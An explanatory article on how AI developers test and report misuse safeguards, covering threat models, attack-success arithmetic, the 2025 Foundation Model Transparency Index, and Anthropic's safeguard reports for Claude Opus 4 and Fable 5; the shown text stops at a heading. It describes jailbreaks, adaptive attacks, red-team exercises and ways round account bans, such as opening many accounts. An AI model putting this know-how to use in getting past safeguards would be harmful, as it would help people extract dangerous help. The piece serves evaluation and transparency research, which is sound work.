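# How AI developers report tests of their safeguards, and what a published threat model should specify

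## What a safeguard test measures and why it needs a threat model

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, add safeguards meant to stop people from using those models to cause serious harm, for instance to build a weapon or break into a computer network. They test these safeguards and publish some of the results, usually in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and protections. Some developers call it a model card or model report. A typical result is the percentage of harmful requests that the safeguards blocked, or the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attempts in a test that obtained the harmful output.

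Such a percentage means little alone because it depends on who the testers assumed would attack, how those attackers reached the model, and which outputs counted as failures. Developers differ a good deal in how much of this they disclose, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

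### Safeguards, and two kinds of test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines a misuse safeguard as a technical measure that developers use "to prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models". In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the safeguards they would expect a leading developer to use, four of which come up often.

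- **Refusal training** changes the model itself. The developer trains it to decline certain requests, so a person who asks how to make a nerve agent gets a refusal.
- **Input and output filters** are separate programs around the model. An input filter screens the request before it reaches the model. An output filter screens the reply, so if an innocent-looking question about fermentation draws an answer about growing a dangerous bacterium, the user never receives it.
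- **Account bans** work over time. Someone keeps sending suspicious requests, and the company suspends the account, then warns the user, then closes the account for good.
- **Identity checks** make the ban stick. If opening an account requires a verified government login, the person cannot simply return the next morning under another name.

The AI Security Institute groups safeguards by function. System safeguards limit what people can get from a model they can reach. Access safeguards keep threat actors (the kinds of people or groups a developer worries about) from reaching the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as people discover new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past safeguards.

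A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard evaluation measures what users can get out of it. The two are easy to confuse because a model that refuses every question in a virology test gets the same score, zero, as a model that knows no virology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, therefore separates them by timing and method. Testers usually look for the upper limit of a model's capabilities before the developer adds safeguards, using every available method, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They test the safeguards afterwards, mostly by writing prompts. They should test again whenever the developer changes the safeguards, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger product, because these changes can make the earlier result out of date even if the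 model's name stays the same.

Capability tests and safeguard tests also support different safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once that stops being true, the developer has to argue that the safeguards hold, and that argument depends mostly on the safeguard evaluation.

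Clymer and colleagues link the two tests with a scale. In their hypothetical example, a developer keeps a version of the model trained to answer everything, and grades the replies that testers extract from the protected version from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Neither test alone measures uplift, which is how much the model raises a threat actor's chance of causing harm compared with not having it. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring uplift through controlled trials, in which one group works with the model and another has, say, only web search.

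### Where threat models come from

A threat model specifies who might attack, with what resources and access, what they want to obtain, and what would count as success. The idea comes from computer security. It took hold in machine learning through research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err, such as a photograph altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. Researchers repeatedly proposed defences against these inputs that others then broke. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks on seven such defences, and its advice on evaluation begins with defining a precise and realistic threat model.

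In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that a threat model typically contains assumptions about three things.

- **Goals.** In malware detection, an attacker wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless. Making it flag a harmless program may not interest anyone.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know everything about the model (white-box access) or only what comes back from queries (black-box access). The default should be that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that security researchers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but should not count on hiding the design.
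- **Capabilities.** The attacker needs some limit, since a person who can rewrite the model's parameters defeats any defence. For images the usual limit is D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the distance between them and ε a small number.

Other researchers adopted the same three-part definition within the year, as in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

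Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a stated threat model so that claims about it can be falsified. If a developer claims that a defence works but never specifies against whom, then either no attack can refute the claim, because the developer can always reply that the defence was not meant for that attacker, or any attack can. A stated threat model also limits which attacks critics can count against the defence. If a developer claims only that a defence resists one class of changes to an image, an attack from another class may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

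Not all advice about testing image classifiers applies to a chat service. The 2018 paper rejected artificial limits on an attacker's computing effort, such as a cap of several thousand attack iterations. That seems right for an attacker working on a private copy of a model. But a company that hosts a model can count a user's attempts and close the account, so a limit on attempts may be realistic there. Whether it is depends on how well the bans work, which needs its own test. Clymer and colleagues propose that one red team (people engaged to attack a system to find its weaknesses early) attack the safeguards without having its accounts banned, while a separate team tries to get around the identity checks.

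### Users, access routes and output types

When developers report on safeguards, they most often leave three parts of the threat model unclear.

A threat model should first specify the users. "Malicious actors" could mean a bored teenager or a state laboratory. Clymer and colleagues are more specific. They define the threat actor as a novice, an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work. A safeguard that makes this person give up may barely slow a funded team, so a test against novices is not evidence of how well the safeguard would work against that team. The number of malicious users matters as well as their skill, as the arithmetic below shows.

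The access route, the way a user reaches the model, is often just as vague. People may use a chat product, an API (a connection for software), a cloud platform, a fine-tuning service, a programme for vetted users, or a copy of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can run after downloading them. The protections differ by route. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can enforce an output filter on a model running on the user's own machine, and that people with the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training. A company also cannot ban anyone from using a file they have downloaded. A safeguard evaluation therefore tests a deployment configuration, meaning one model together with the safeguards on a given route for a given class of user, and a result such as "the model blocked 99%" leaves most of that configuration unspecified.

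A threat model should also specify the output type, which is the kind of output that a safeguard should block: written instructions, working code, images, or actions that the model takes with tools. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) specifies its threat model well. The attacker sends a single text prompt, sees the reply, and has no access to the weights or the filters. The benchmark explicitly excludes images and attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation, so readers can see that a good score is no evidence that a safeguard would stop an attacker who uploads a photograph or asks a follow-up question.

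Even within one output type, testers have to decide what counts as a failure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attack methods against three small open-weight models and graded the results in three ways. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a second AI model graded the replies for how specific and convincing they were. The researchers read 50 of this method's replies from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. They had no independent human labels for each reply, so they leave open which figure is closer to the truth. A developer could publish either one as the "attack success rate".

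### An invented example: 99% blocked

Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent. (The filter and both services here are invented.) If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Two companies can truthfully publish the same figure, "99% blocked", for services that carry different risks. One service bans users after 10 attempts, so a user there succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 10%. The other has no effective ban, so a patient user can make 200 attempts and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87%.

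If the user at the stricter service can open 20 accounts and make 10 attempts on each, the total is 200 attempts and the chance of success is back to 87%, so the protection came from the identity check at least as much as from the filter. If 100 different people try 10 times each, about ten will succeed, and at least one almost certainly will. When one success is enough to cause the harm in question, a developer who reports only the odds for a single user omits the most important figure, which is the chance that at least one person succeeds.

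(A company could also reach 100% by blocking every message. A blocked share therefore needs the false-positive rate beside it, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks.)

Nguyen and colleagues observed this effect when they sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small older model. In the baseline run, no request counted as a success under any grading method. When they collected 100 replies to each request, the stricter grader counted at least one reply as a success for half of the requests, and the refusal-phrase check did so for all of them. Some of those replies were incoherent or off topic, and grading 100 replies per request gives a grader 100 chances to err, so the 50% may be too high. The model also had no filters or bans around it. Still, a single refusal per request would have been poor evidence that the model would keep refusing.

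The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Neither assumption holds in practice, so the result can be too high or too low. If a filter always treats the same message the same way, a message it blocks once will be blocked all 200 times. The 1% may also be an average. Perhaps one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, in which case persisting with any one request doesn't help.

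Real attackers learn from blocked attempts what the filter reacts to and change their next attempt, which pushes the error the other way. Once they find a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain, their later attempts succeed nearly every time, and they can share the method with others. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows the same approach and reports figures only from attackers who know the defence they face. Carlini and colleagues had already said in 2019 that tests which don't adapt the attack to the defence are "of very limited utility".

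A success rate should be reported with the conditions of the test. The researchers in the 2025 study spent considerable resources, so their results do not show that every safeguard would fail 90% of the time against, for example, a novice with ten attempts and one account. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, does not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the grading method is unclear, and it recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test. Some developers already do this for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and Bengio and colleagues chart these developers' own figures for success within 10 attempts. Someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats the choice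 of measures and thresholds for a given level of risk as a problem that still needs work.

### Who could check a published claim

Members of the public can check whether the claim is complete, even though they cannot rerun the test. If the developer states the users, route, output type and number of attempts, a customer or journalist can tell whether "99% blocked" refers to the product they are looking at, and whether that product is more like the service with the ban or the one without.

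Outside researchers could try to prove the claim wrong. For closed models, they can only send inputs and study the replies, as Zingg and colleagues observe, so they depend on the developer for the test requests, the grading rules and the exact configuration. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what developers disclose, includes an indicator for whether a developer releases the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat a test of its safeguards. Account bans are another obstacle, because a company that closes suspicious accounts may close the researchers' too.

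Regulators with the power to demand unpublished records could also compare the configuration the company tested with the one it sells, read the replies used to calculate the percentage, and ask how many banned users came back. Some of this material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. The clearest example is a list of the requests a filter misses. The AI Security Institute therefore suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant third parties for criticism and publish a version that is redacted where necessary.

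## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what thirteen companies disclosed

Only three of thirteen large AI developers published any evaluation of how well their safeguards worked, and none released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat one. Those counts come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the scorecard's third edition, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies build other products on.)

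The latest edition appeared in December 2025. Stanford's broader annual AI Index, published in April 2026, used the 2025 transparency scores, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Those scores describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they don't show what the companies disclosed about later models.

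### How the researchers scored the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern how a company built its model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. A company earns a point by disclosing enough, whatever the disclosure shows, so a developer that published a thorough test in which its safeguards failed should earn the same point as if they had held.

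The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The researchers then compiled reports for six companies they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched these companies' public documents both by hand and with an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found relevant information on 13 indicators that the manual search had missed, and missed information on 8 that the manual search had found. The researchers combined the results, but because each search missed so much, both may have missed some of the same information.

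Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could reply. On average they clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost 10 points, to 40.69 out of 100. The researchers acknowledge that a company can therefore get a noticeably higher score by putting more work into its replies.

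They also gave companies a sample answer for each indicator. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples, and IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's three years. I wouldn't hold that against IBM, since a scorecard is partly meant to teach companies what to publish. (The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers state that these did not affect the scores.)

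### The five indicators on mitigations

The researchers write of "mitigations" rather than safeguards. The word is broader, because their list of risks includes accidental harms as well as misuse. Five indicators cover mitigations, and a company earns them by disclosing the following:

- the mitigations it applied in post-training, the stage after the main training run in which a developer teaches a model how to behave and what to refuse
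- which of the risks it considered each mitigation is meant to reduce
- an evaluation of the mitigations' impact
- code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce that evaluation
- the security measures that prevent someone from stealing or leaking the model's weights.

The table shows which points each company earned. The researchers name the companies that earned the first three points and report that no company earned the fourth. Subtracting those points from each company's total gives the theft column.

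| Company | Lists mitigations | Maps them to risks | Publishes an evaluation | Makes it reproducible | Describes theft prevention | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Google | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
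| Writer | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Mistral | No | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Meta | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| **Companies earning the point** | **8** | **5** | **3** | **0** | **8** | **24 of 65** |

The companies earned 24 of 65 points, or 37%, but this overstates how open they are about safeguards. Eight of those points, including Mistral's only one, are for theft prevention, which concerns someone copying the model rather than a user asking it for something dangerous. Without that indicator, the companies earned 16 of 52 points, or 31%.

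Google, Writer and DeepSeek list their mitigations without matching them to risks. A reader might learn that a company trained its model to refuse some requests, but not whether that training targeted biological weapons, fraud or insults. An outside tester wouldn't know which requests to send to check the safeguard.

A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it disclosed about mitigations. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, yet OpenAI earned twice as many mitigation points. Writer did better in other areas, such as describing the computing power it used in training. Developers that release their models' weights also scored higher overall than those that don't, but lower on mitigations, with 32% for the five open developers and 40% for the eight closed ones. With so few companies, the gap on mitigations could easily be due to chance.

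### Capability results are far more common

All of the thirteen companies except Midjourney, which makes images, published evaluations of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release, and three published an evaluation of their mitigations.

The researchers suggest commercial reasons for the gap between twelve and three, including that good capability results help to sell a model. Timing does not explain the gap. To earn the capability point, a company had to test before release and publish at release. The definition of the mitigation point sets no such deadline, so a company could publish its evaluation months later and still qualify.

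Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability evaluations. IBM did the same for its risk evaluation, and no company did so for mitigations. Some of the mitigation material is an information hazard, which is a good reason to withhold it. A developer that gave everything to a government tester and published nothing would presumably still score zero on reproducibility. But danger can't fully explain the lack of disclosure, because most capability tests contain nothing dangerous and eleven of the thirteen companies did not make those reproducible either.

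AI21 Labs earned the point for evaluating risks but not the one for evaluating mitigations. A company can do the first without the second because measuring a safeguard's impact requires testing the model with and without it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a position paper based on a review of leading developers' disclosures, found that companies rarely test both versions of a model and argues that either result alone can mislead.

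If a model with safeguards gives harmful help on 2% of requests, readers can't tell from that figure alone how much the safeguards contribute. If the rate without safeguards is 3%, the safeguards make little difference, and the model may lack the capability to give much harmful help. If that rate is 60%, almost all the safety comes from the safeguards, and a working jailbreak would be serious.

### Would any figure earn the point?

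Three companies earned the point for evaluating their mitigations. Under the index's one-line definition, a developer must evaluate and disclose the impact of its post-training mitigations. The definition does not require the developer to specify any part of a threat model, such as the attacker, access route or output type. Nor does it require the evaluation to be about misuse, so on a literal reading a test of whether training made the model less biased could qualify. The same reading might exclude filters and account bans, which operate outside the model rather than through its training.

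One-line definitions can understate what the scorers required, though. The scorers worked from longer notes, which the researchers published separately, and they were sometimes strict. The definition for bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) requires only a public programme that covers the model, but Anthropic did not get the point because it had not disclosed key terms of its programme. The scorers may have been equally strict about mitigations.

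*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave IBM the point for its answer on risk evaluation, and quotes part of that answer. IBM named a test framework, ATTAQ, and gave one score for each of seven harms, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. The quoted passage does not describe an attacker, an access route or a number of attempts. The scores are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, while the index lists IBM's flagship model as Granite 3.3.

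If that was enough for a risk evaluation, a figure without a threat model was probably enough for a mitigation evaluation too. I'm less sure of this than of the counts, because the two indicators have separate notes.

Yes-or-no scoring also hides differences between the three successful companies, which all received the same point. Anthropic and OpenAI offered their flagship models through an API, while IBM let people download Granite's weights. An evaluation of Granite as IBM released it provides little information about a copy whose refusal training someone has removed.

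Because the bar is low, failing it is more informative than passing it. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI passed, but the evidence they published may be strong or weak, and readers can tell which only by checking the companies' own reports. For the other ten companies, neither the company nor the researchers could identify any sufficient evaluation.

### Parts of a threat model under other indicators

Other parts of the index cover some of what a threat model needs. The index awards points for naming a model's five main distribution channels, which are close to access routes, and for stating who may use the model and for what. Every company published its permitted and prohibited uses. But the index scores each of these disclosures separately, so a company could earn all of the points without connecting the disclosures to a test. For example, it could list an app and an API, ban weapons research and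 report a block rate without saying whether it measured that rate in the app or through the API, or which prohibited uses the test covered.

Five indicators cover protections around the model, which the researchers call downstream mitigations. Examples are defences against attacks in the company's own products and extra protections for business customers. Companies averaged 75% on these indicators, about double their average on the model's own mitigations. The higher average doesn't show that these protections work better, because here too a company can earn every indicator by describing the measures or documentation it provides, and none of the definitions requires evidence that they work.

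The index has two indicators for account enforcement, one for describing how the company enforces its usage policy and one for publishing statistics on it. These disclosures would be valuable because, as the invented example of two services showed, a ban after ten attempts can matter as much as the filter. The researchers found that OpenAI's disclosure on enforcement had worsened since the 2024 edition, when it came from the GPT-4 system card. That card described automated classifiers and human reviewers, followed by warnings, temporary suspensions and, in severe cases, bans. The researchers found the o3 system card much sparser, and the passage they quote from it concerns only the model's ability to refuse to generate an image.

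### Did disclosure get worse?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers changed the test between the two editions. They wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept only 9 unchanged, and they deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the results, nevertheless presents them as a fall in openness across the industry.

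The companies also changed, and fewer of them cooperated. The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Lower participation is itself a sign of less openness. It also lowers the average score, because outsiders had to write some of the reports and could not find everything that a company could disclose.

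Nine companies appeared in both editions, so comparing their scores avoids the effect of changes in which companies were included. Seven of the nine scored lower in 2025, with large falls at Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), while IBM and Writer rose. The new indicators still affect this comparison, so specific disclosures that a company stopped making are better evidence of a decline. For example, Meta described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, including help with terrorism and theft, but made no similar disclosure for Llama 4.

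The index does not show whether companies now disclose more or less about their safeguards, because the 37% is the first score on a new set of indicators. The researchers replaced the earlier indicators on describing and demonstrating mitigations with ones on listing mitigations and mapping them to risks, and they added one on theft.

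## Anthropic's safeguards reports and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has published a more precise account of who might misuse its models to make biological weapons than of who might misuse them for cyberattacks. In June 2026, a US government order led the company to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for about 18 days. The reported doubts were about the model's cyber safeguards.

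Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company had met the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections Anthropic commits to as its models become more capable. ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report is a redacted version of an internal one and is about 25 pages long. It accompanied Claude Opus 4 but is separate from that model's system card.

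Anthropic gave Opus 4 this level of protection as a precaution. According to a companion report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not concluded that the model needed it but could not rule it out. Anthropic made its own interpretation of the standard, which was that it required significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm rather than on every path. It set no numerical target because it thought nobody could estimate the risk from real-world statistics. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly.

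### Why the 2025 threat model centres on universal jailbreaks

The threat actor in the safeguards report is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic assumes this actor would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making such a weapon involves many difficult steps. Anthropic developed the threat model with outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

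If that assumption is right, one leaked answer doesn't help much. The person needs a universal jailbreak that also leaves the model's answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak "highly effective", and most of the report is about how hard it is to find one and how quickly the company could respond.

Someone might instead quickly extract a good plan and then spend months carrying it out without the model. Anthropic provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, but admitted it could not confidently say how likely they were. It also accepts that its protection is weaker against approaches to these weapons that it did not focus on.

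Anthropic considers seven ways a threat actor might get help, and thinks the most likely is a jailbreak that anyone can find with a web search. In the other six, the threat actor finds a jailbreak alone, obtains one privately, abuses an exemption from the filters, steals the model's weights, uses a copy that somebody else stole, or asks harmless-looking questions whose answers together provide dangerous help. Anthropic judges these six unlikely but gives no probability for any of them.

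For the web-search route, Anthropic did expect effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project. It adds that the jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers worse. But a patient user could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked. The forecast is therefore reassuring only if short bursts of help are not enough, and Anthropic was unsure about that.

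### Users, platforms and weapons in the 2025 report

Anthropic exempts some customers from its models' real-time filters because their legitimate work would trigger the filters. Anthropic vets these customers by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and has adequate security. It also monitors their use and looks for leaked account credentials. Neither 2025 document gives the number of exempt customers, so a reader cannot judge how many accounts an attacker could try to steal to reach the unfiltered model.

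Anthropic describes the access routes less precisely. Its policy requires it to document how its protections hold on partners' platforms, where the safeguards may differ. In the safeguards report, the company says only that it keeps this documentation internal for confidentiality reasons. It gives slightly more detail in the companion report, listing filters that are consistent across platforms and monitoring with "some technical implementation differences". It names no platform in that list, so someone using Opus 4 through a cloud company could not tell which differences applied.

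The standard covers four kinds of weapon, but the launch filters covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in the companion report. The large public red-team exercise that Anthropic cites as evidence tested an earlier set of filters with questions about chemical weapons, which the launch filters did not yet cover. A reader needs both documents to discover this mismatch.

Anthropic withheld the details of its biological scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts. It was more open about who might steal the model's weights. Its list of potential attackers includes terrorist organisations, criminal hackers and corporate spies, and explicitly excludes nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders. There is no comparable list for people who misuse the model through an ordinary account.

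### How strong the 2025 evidence was

In the public exercise, Anthropic asked red-teamers to obtain sufficiently detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four obtained such answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50 hours.

Anthropic uses that average to argue that its bug bounty pays well. The top reward of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. But the average covers only the people who succeeded, not the 335 who got past the first question and never finished, so an ordinary participant could expect to earn much less. The average is also of little use for judging the web-search route, since one person's 50 hours could save everyone else the work.

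The successful jailbreaks seemed to make the model less useful. On seven of the eight questions, an unprotected model gave more detailed answers than the jailbroken one. On the sixth question, for example, the unprotected model averaged 9.6 and the jailbroken one 6.0. The jailbroken model scored higher only on the second question, averaging 4.8 to the unprotected model's 4.4. Anthropic points out that participants moved on once they reached the passing score, so some of the gap reflects the rules of the exercise.

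Anthropic mostly used automated tests on the filters it prepared for launch. The filters blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples, which Anthropic made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. This measures resistance to known attacks on a small set of questions, not to attackers who adapt. Anthropic warns that these filters might be easier to defeat than those in the public exercise, because they were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests.

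Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair its safeguards. It split about 16,000 recorded red-team prompts by date and trained new filters on variations of the earlier half. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building a new filter took under an hour, although Anthropic expected that deploying it could take days.

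A small uplift trial comes closest to testing the threat model itself. Anthropic recruited 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The third group did about as well as the internet group, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

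These participants match the assumed threat actor, and the trial measured what they could do rather than how many messages a filter blocked. But each group had eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

### One model with several sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber filters and went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. In its launch post, Anthropic also announced that it would give selected biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry filters off and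 the cyber filters on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, likewise describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards.

A single safeguard result cannot describe both configurations, as two tests in the June card show. When Anthropic sent harmful requests from 16 policy areas through the API, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%. The difference is within the margin of error, so nobody could tell from these figures alone that the two products are protected differently. The other test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning software flaws into working attacks. Mythos 5 managed to run its own code on more than half of the 41 targets, while Fable 5's cyber filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

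When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose the fallback instead.

An app user whose request triggers the filters may therefore still get an answer. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 gives such a user no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 would. In a test on the Firefox browser's code, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials without safeguards, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's cyber filters are meant to keep users from getting that extra ability, but users can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 gives.

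The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes its harmful-request scores for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early June, because it updates filters and system prompts on a different schedule from its models. Two days after the launch, it revised the card to describe a changed safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models.

The 2026 threat model for biology includes stronger attackers than the 2025 one. Anthropic kept its category for people with basic technical training and also assessed Mythos 5 against a second category, for well-resourced teams trying to develop novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the second threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included plant-disease specialists.

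Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. It also wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights. It deferred a comprehensive review of these threat models and safeguards to a later Risk Report.

### The cyber tests published before the suspension

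Anthropic published more detail about attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, including several unfavourable results. It distinguished universal jailbreaks from task-specific ones, which make the model complete a single cyber task. Most testers used a set of realistic tasks that earlier Claude models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the likely cause would be its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

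| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful requests within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but not reliable completion |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
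| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
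| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. According to the card, about 1,000 hours came from a public competition in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, behind similar but not identical filters. They also had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, which would give a real attacker an obvious advantage.

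The unnamed partner and the AI Security Institute both tested the launch safeguards. The partner got no harmful answers to single requests, while the Institute got some within a few hours. The results probably differ because the partner used 30 jailbreaks that were already public, whereas the Institute's specialists developed one during the test. "Fable 5 resists single harmful requests" was therefore true for an attacker copying methods from the internet, but not for a skilled team with a few hours to work. The Institute called its results interim and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models.

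Anthropic said it expected the filters to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it did not define "hold up". The Institute had beaten the filters within hours if a single harmful answer counts as a failure, but the filters were still holding when Anthropic published the card if failure requires a universal jailbreak for long, multi-step attacks.

The next table compares how clearly Anthropic specified each part of the threat model. The 2026 columns draw on both the card and the launch post.

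| Part of the threat model | Biological weapons, 2025 | Biology and chemistry, 2026 | Cyberattacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Specified: people with basic technical training | Specified: the same people, plus well-resourced teams | Vague: "bad actors", without a stated skill level, budget or number |
| Exempt users | Vague: vetted organisations, number not given | Vague: a small number of researchers | Partly specified: Project Glasswing partners |
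| Access route | Vague: partner platforms not named, differences kept internal | Partly specified: different fallback in apps and API | Partly specified: different fallback in apps and API |
| Output type | Partly specified: detailed guidance, scenarios withheld | Broad: most biology and chemistry requests | Specified: exploits, malware and attacks on target systems |
| What counts as failure | Partly specified: a highly effective universal jailbreak | Not specified: review deferred | Unclear whether single answers count |

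### The order of June 12

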